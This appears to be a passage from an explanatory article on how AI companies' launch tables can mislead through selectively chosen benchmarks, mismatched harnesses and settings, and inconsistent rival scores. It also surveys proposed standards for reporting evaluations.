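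xAI may not have had a cons@64 score for o3-mini-high to copy, since the competition was a week old. It could presumably have produced one. The 86.6 came from MathArena, an outside testing site, so OpenAI's model was open to outside testers, and 64 answers to 30 questions make 1,920 requests. xAI could also have led with the pass@1 scores, which its announcement included. The mini model did well enough by that measure on other tests. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it beat o3-mini-high in its usual mode on the previous year's AIME, on the science benchmark GPQA and on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

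A rival's score can also come out too low when the company claiming an advance tests the rival's model itself. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a re-examination of seven papers that claimed to improve models' reasoning through further training. The papers had significantly understated how well the models did before the training, and the re-examination did not find the claimed gains.

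### What four chosen wins are worth

Suppose two models are equally good, so each wins any given test with probability 1/2. One company runs ten tests and publishes four. It can display four wins whenever its model wins at least four of the ten, and the chance of that is

- 1 − (1 + 10 + 45 + 120)/1024 = 83%

where the numbers in brackets count the ways of winning none, one, two or three tests. If the company had named four tests in advance, its chance of winning them all would have been 1/16, or about 6%.

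Four wins are much weaker evidence that a model is better when the company picks them from ten tests than when the four tests are named in advance. A better model that wins each test with probability 0.7 would win four tests named in advance 24% of the time. An equal model would do so 3.8 times less often, so the four wins favour "better" over "equal" by 3.8 to 1. When the company picks from ten, the better model can show four wins 99% of the time and the equal one 83%, which lowers the ratio to 1.2 to 1.

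| Tests run, four shown | Equal model can show four wins | Better model can show four wins | Evidence for "better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 24% | 3.8 to 1 |
| 6 | 34% | 74% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 83% | 99% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 20 | 99.9% | almost 100% | 1.0 to 1 |

A reader who first considers the two possibilities equally likely should be 79% confident in "better" after four wins on tests fixed in advance, but 54% confident after four wins picked from ten tests. The hidden results can reverse the conclusion. If the model won four of the ten and lost six, all ten results together would favour "equal" by 5.6 to 1. Readers of a launch announcement usually don't know how many tests the company ran, so they can't tell which row of the table applies.

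The calculation assumes that benchmark results are independent, but they are correlated. A model that does well on one mathematics test tends to do well on the next. In the extreme case, where all ten tests always have the same winner, an equal model can show four wins only half the time, and the company gains nothing by picking tests. But four wins are then no stronger evidence than one, and favour "better" over "equal" by just 1.4 to 1 (0.7/0.5), even on tests fixed in advance. Correlation therefore limits what a company can gain by choosing tests, but it also makes a long row of wins weaker evidence than it appears.

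How strongly benchmarks correlate depends on which models are compared. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Their formula predicts a model's score from the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and it fits well on benchmarks with plenty of data. Much of that fit comes from comparing weak models with strong ones. The ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another, while the best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year. When models are this close, their particular strengths matter more. Anthropic's models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Launch tables mostly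 compare close rivals, so the choice between coding tests and image tests could decide which model comes first.

### Attempts to measure the effect

The clearest measurement comes from time-series forecasting, the prediction of quantities such as sales or traffic from past values. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 forecasting methods on the same datasets, then looked for the selection of datasets that made each method look best. With four datasets, a typical number in that field, they could present six of the 13 methods (46%) as the best and ten (77%) as among the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. Even with six, 77% of the methods could still reach the top three.

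One of the methods, Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, and a selective author could have presented it as the winner on as many as five datasets. These figures show what an author could achieve by choosing the most favorable subset, not that anyone did so. They also come from methods whose rankings vary widely between datasets. Language models' rankings may be steadier, which would make it harder for a company to improve its model's ranking by choosing which benchmarks to show.

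An older paper, *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), shows how choosing datasets can make even a deliberately bad idea look like an improvement. The researchers changed a standard way of comparing two time series so that it ignored the first quarter of each. The change brought no improvement across the whole archive, but by choosing 20 of its datasets, they could report that it beat the standard method on every one. They added that an outsider has essentially no way of knowing whether an author chose the datasets before or after seeing the results.

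Ho and colleagues looked for a similar effect in language models. They divided recent benchmarks into nine that AI companies report and ten they do not, then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. If companies trained for the benchmarks they report, or reported only the flattering ones, models should look more capable on the first group. They did, by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress at the rates the researchers estimated. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers split the benchmarks at random many times. Random splits often produced gaps about as large (the p-values averaged 0.22), so the result was not statistically significant.

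With only 19 benchmarks, however, the test could have missed a substantial effect. If the random gaps roughly follow a bell curve, a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted gaps in both directions. The data are then compatible with anything from no inflation to inflation of 0.3 or even 0.4 units, which is more than half a year of progress and more than the spread among the ten leading models. The test makes very large general inflation unlikely, but it cannot rule out inflation big enough to change the order of models in a launch table.

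It is also poorly suited to detecting selection by individual companies. A benchmark counted as reported if any of eight companies had published a score on it. If OpenAI left out a benchmark on which its new model lost, but Google published a score on it, the benchmark would still count as reported. Omissions that help different companies on different benchmarks could also cancel out in the average. Google DeepMind, one of the eight, paid for the research and employs two of its five authors, though the researchers published their code.

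### Innocent omissions and published losses

Some omissions make a launch table more accurate. In its technical report on Gemini, Google withheld the results for LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, because it had found leaked test data in the model's training material. The score would probably have overstated Gemini's ability. The same report showed Gemini Ultra behind GPT-4 on HellaSwag, 87.8% to 95.3%, a wider gap than any lead Google claimed on MMLU. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI later cited flawed tests as a reason for abandoning that benchmark.

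Cost may also explain why some results are missing. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a bill of $40,000 for running nine models on nine benchmarks, and one of $26,000 for testing GPT-6 Astra on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. Bills that large can keep a university group from running the tests, but they are a weak excuse for a company that has just paid to train a leading model.

xAI, for its part, has published losses as well. Its table for Grok 3 without reasoning included SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, on which Google's Gemini 2.0 was ahead by 44.3% to 43.6%. The table for Grok 4.6 in August 2026 went much further, according to the blog Onyx Digital Intelligence (2026), in *The table was honest*. It compared the model with its predecessor and two rivals on ten benchmarks, and marked the best score in each row in bold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had five of the best scores, OpenAI's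 GPT-5.6 Sol had two, and Grok 4.6 had three. Three equally good models would win 3.3 rows each on average, so a reader of the full table would conclude that Grok 4.6 was roughly level with the other two. xAI also stated that it had used the best available score for each rival, which is the reverse of what it had done with o3-mini-high.

xAI featured five of the full table's ten rows in tabs above it, so a hurried reader might see only those results. The table left out Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On its first benchmark, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Fable 5 had the highest score shown, at 62, and Grok 4.6 had 61. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence, Opus 5 scored two points higher than Grok 4.6, which would put it ahead of every model xAI included.

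## Launch tables in 2026 and proposals for standard reporting

A few weeks after Grok 4.6, four more companies launched models within one week of September 2026: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1), Google (Gemini 3.8 Flash), Meta (Muse Spark 1.3) and OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra). The DeepSWE benchmark tests models as agents that use software tools to complete long, multi-step programming tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on it, Gemini 73.7%, Astra 74.1% and Muse Spark 75.4%. These scores came from different test set-ups, which the companies had only partly disclosed. Marie (2026) warned in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that readers who relied on the published benchmarks might conclude that Meta now had the best coding model and that Fable 5.1 was far behind.

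### Where the numbers in a table come from

Google mostly tested only its own models. According to Marie, it took rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard, their office-work scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Claude Opus 5's computer-use score from Anthropic's announcement the same week. Meta used a similar mix of sources. Google's notes for an earlier model, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, set the same default of using rivals' self-reported numbers. In those notes, Google also ruled out majority voting for its own scores unless otherwise noted, a change from its practice with Gemini Ultra.

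The scores for Anthropic's models in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* come from several sources. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself on a medical benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, its three Claude scores match Anthropic's exactly. The makers of OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, produced the score for Opus 5. On two other tests, the scores listed under Fable are from Mythos, a version of the model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI disclosed most of this in footnotes.

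Marie thinks it is acceptable for a company to quote a published score if it names the source and the test conditions are the same. The problem is when a company runs new tests of its own model with the newest harness and the highest effort setting, but uses older or lower-effort results for its rivals.

The tables gave quite different scores for the same older models.

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's figure | OpenAI's figure | Meta's figure |
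|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

OpenAI partly explained why its OSWorld 2.0 score for Opus 5 differed from Anthropic's. Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading, while OpenAI used official settings and only the tasks that work without internet access. Astra scored 72.6% on those tasks, 2.4 points above OpenAI's figure for Opus 5 but 2.8 points below Anthropic's. The scoring rule can also change which model leads. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* gives two sets of OSWorld scores, and Opus 5 leads Muse Spark by 68.3% to 66.9% with credit for partly finished tasks but trails by 31.4% to 32.0% when only finished tasks count.

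AutomationBench tests business workflows. Meta's scores for two older models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are about twice as high as the other companies' scores for them. Marie suspects that Meta used a different edition of the benchmark, harness, set of tools, budget or scoring rule. Astra is probably stronger than Muse Spark on this test, even though its reported score is lower (41.4% against 49.6%). Astra scored 14.5 points above Opus 5 in OpenAI's table, while Muse Spark scored slightly below Opus 5 in Meta's. OpenAI probably copied its Opus 5 figure from Anthropic, so the 14.5-point gap might itself be a mismatched comparison. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are close, which suggests that their set-ups were similar.

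Scores can differ even between one company's own pages. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, the developer site Tenten lists Google's launch scores as 89.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 85.8% for its predecessor. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives 90.8% and 81.6%, an improvement of 9.2 points rather than 3.6.

OpenAI also changed its table after publishing it. The technology site TNW reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Fortune had compared archived copies and found five altered metrics. Fable 5.1's score on a set of very hard mathematics problems fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Astra's hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. Two of Anthropic's scores on the medical benchmark went up, so the changes did not all favour OpenAI. The company told Fortune that most evaluations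 have noise of a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen, of the data company Snorkel AI, said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch and suggested requiring companies to explain any change to a published figure.

### How much the harness matters

An agent may take hundreds of steps, and its harness controls what information is kept from earlier steps, as well as the settings that matter in any test. The agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

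The clearest measurement comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored by how many actions a model needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, keeping only a record of the moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text.

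ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested Astra both ways on games it had not made public. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

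With OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the standard harness. Changing the effort setting moved the score by as much as 45 points in the standard harness, but hardly affected it with OpenAI's features. The higher-scoring runs also cost less.

OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used the company's own harness. The scores for the two older models came from the standard one. TNW, which admitted repeating the mismatch in its own launch coverage, gave the matched scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

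The comparison with Opus 5 is even weaker. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the foundation tested that model only at high effort because time was short. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort in the standard harness, which reduces its lead from almost 70 points to about 25. A better harness for Opus 5 might close the remaining gap. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported that Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, and TNW reported that the model had completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. These are vendors' results, and they would overstate the model's performance if they came from the public games, on which Sol's standard score was nearly twice as high as on the unpublished ones. But they make it doubtful that the gap between 99.9% and 30.2% mainly reflects a difference between the models.

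Harnesses also had large effects on older models' scores. Marie cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points with a better programming harness. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that even on MMLU, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% with one harness and 48.8% with another.

### Identical settings or each maker's best

ARC Prize built its standard harness to give every model the same minimal interface. According to The Decoder, it responded to OpenAI's July experiment by saying that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. The foundation also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. Score differences are easier to attribute to the models when they all have the same tools and memory.

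OpenAI objects that its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and that its products preserve this reasoning for customers. A harness that deletes the reasoning tests the model in a condition few customers would choose. Any developer can switch on OpenAI's two settings, which are ordinary features that the company says it did not design for ARC-AGI-3. Its 99.9% score is therefore a much better guide to what users can get than Ultra's CoT@32 score was in 2023.

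Identical settings can also favor one model over another. Batzner and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 each ran in the same two harnesses. Switching harnesses substantially raised one version's accuracy and lowered the other's. Whoever picks the common harness can therefore influence the ranking without intending to.

Using each maker's best settings can also skew comparisons, because companies will work harder on their own models than on their rivals'. It is also hard to tell a normal product setting from one tuned for a test. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code and avoid unnecessary files. It said the text resembled part of the instructions in Codex, its coding product, and that it had not optimised the text for the test. Astra still finished just behind Fable 5. Choosing the best of several settings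 also lets luck raise the score. OpenAI reported each model's highest score at any effort level, which for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 was 99.9% at high effort. An earlier draft for journalists gave 98.6%, the same as ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The difference is small, but it would be larger on a noisier test, for the same reason that the best of 27 LMArena variants tends to be overrated.

ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result, clearly labelled. This is the best solution on offer, provided that rival models get both tests too. Buyers can use the standard scores to compare models, the other scores to see what a customer could achieve, and the gap between them to judge how much depends on the harness. If only the new model had both scores, its maker could still compare the higher one with its rivals' standard scores.

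### What the reporting proposals would catch

One remedy is for a single group to test every model in the same way. Stanford researchers did this in 2022 with HELM, which covered 30 models. Before then, the average model had results on 17.9% of HELM's core tests, and some prominent models had no test in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0%. Uniform testing prevents mismatched settings and stops companies from leaving out tests they lose, but it can handicap a model that works better in a different harness.

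Errors can also go unnoticed. When Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks, about 92% of the individual scores on a test of factual recall matched HELM's. On a reasoning test, HELM's official records contained empty replies from the model Pythia, all scored as zero. The re-run produced replies, some of them correct. The researchers could find this only because HELM had published each model answer.

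*Every Eval Ever* proposes a common format for such records. The format covers who ran the test, which model they tested and how they accessed it, what settings they used, and how they calculated the score. Entries can also include every question and answer. By May 2026 the project had collected more than 200,000 results. When two parties report different scores for the same model, the collection keeps both. The format would help readers spot mismatched comparisons if testers filled in the settings, but they mostly don't. Averaged over the 31 formats in the collection, only 23% of entries gave the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and 23% gave the maximum reply length.

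Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a display from these records that warns readers when settings are missing, documentation is limited, scores come from only one source, or scores differ between sources. They applied it to about 100,000 results.

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.
- For agent benchmarks, every result lacked the plan and the limits under which the agent had worked.
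- Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 groups of scores (52%) differed by more than the 5% threshold for a warning.

The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of those warnings are probably due to chance. On a 30-question test, two questions are enough to exceed it.

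Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which both a developer and an outsider had reported results. Outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers 0.0%. The developers' figure seems too low, since Google, for instance, states in a PDF that it used default sampling settings and high reasoning effort. The collection relies heavily on data that software can convert automatically, and may miss details in documents and footnotes. Still, readers will often miss settings that appear only in footnotes, too.

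Neither project can reveal a result that a company never published. A company could address this by announcing which tests it will use before running them, which would make four wins the stronger kind of evidence described earlier. Evaluation Cards have a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for every benchmark in the collection.

STREAM, a checklist from 2025, asks for more detail but covers only tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria include the exact version tested, the number of questions, how testers drew out the model's best performance, and the uncertainty of the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the checklist to three company reports from spring 2025 and counts a criterion as met if the report satisfies it at least partly.

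| Report | Criteria met, best-documented test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies were not ignoring it, and McCaslin had helped write the standard. None of the reports fully described how testers had tried to get the model to perform at its best. The study also shows how a test's format can affect a comparison. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a multiple-choice virology test with one correct option per question. When the test's makers required models to find all the correct options, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI published its report before the makers recommended the harder format, so there is no reason to suspect a deliberate choice. But a company may prefer a low score in a safety report, and an easy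 test on which two models tie can hide an increase in risk.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail. It would record how people checked the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated requirements the tests contained, and what they did about leaked answers. Any tasks that were more trustworthy than the rest would get a separate score. The audit trail would expose faulty tasks and memorised answers, but not a mismatch between two models' harnesses. Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks too, which outsiders cannot run. Astra led on all three of the internal work tests in OpenAI's table. According to TNW, two Stanford researchers told Fortune that OpenAI's documentation for another internal benchmark, on hallucinations, did not even give the number of questions. One of the researchers,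 Anka Reuel, also co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*.

Official guidance is at an early stage. The US standards agency NIST published a first draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026. All the schemes above are also voluntary.

### Cost, ageing tests and the testers' own choices

Thorough testing is expensive. ARC Prize ran Astra twelve times on one benchmark, at six effort levels in each of two harnesses, and reports that this cost about $360,000. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the tests in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without expensive agent tests or repeated runs. Publishing settings that a company already has costs far less. Filling in forms still takes staff time, and Reuel and colleagues note that developers have been slow to adopt earlier checklists. They therefore extract what they can automatically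 and accept incomplete records. They also give no grades, so a company that leaves fields blank faces little pressure except that readers can see the gaps.

Benchmarks can also go out of date before a reporting standard has time to spread. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Ganhotra reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI found that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, but it did not publicly identify the broken tasks.

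Independent testers lack a company's incentive to favour its own model, but they have to make the same choices about settings. Artificial Analysis tested Astra's programming in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, whereas ARC Prize had started with a common one. Astra scored 67 on the Artificial Analysis programming index and Fable 5.1 led with 70, the reverse of their order on DeepSWE. OpenAI's table included this index but left Fable 5.1's score blank, possibly because the result was not yet available. OpenAI did publish both scores on Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, where Astra trailed Fable 5.1 by 61.2 to 65.7. TNW reported that Artificial Analysis replaced the Intelligence Index soon after the launch with a version that had harder tasks and more private questions, to make it more difficult to game.
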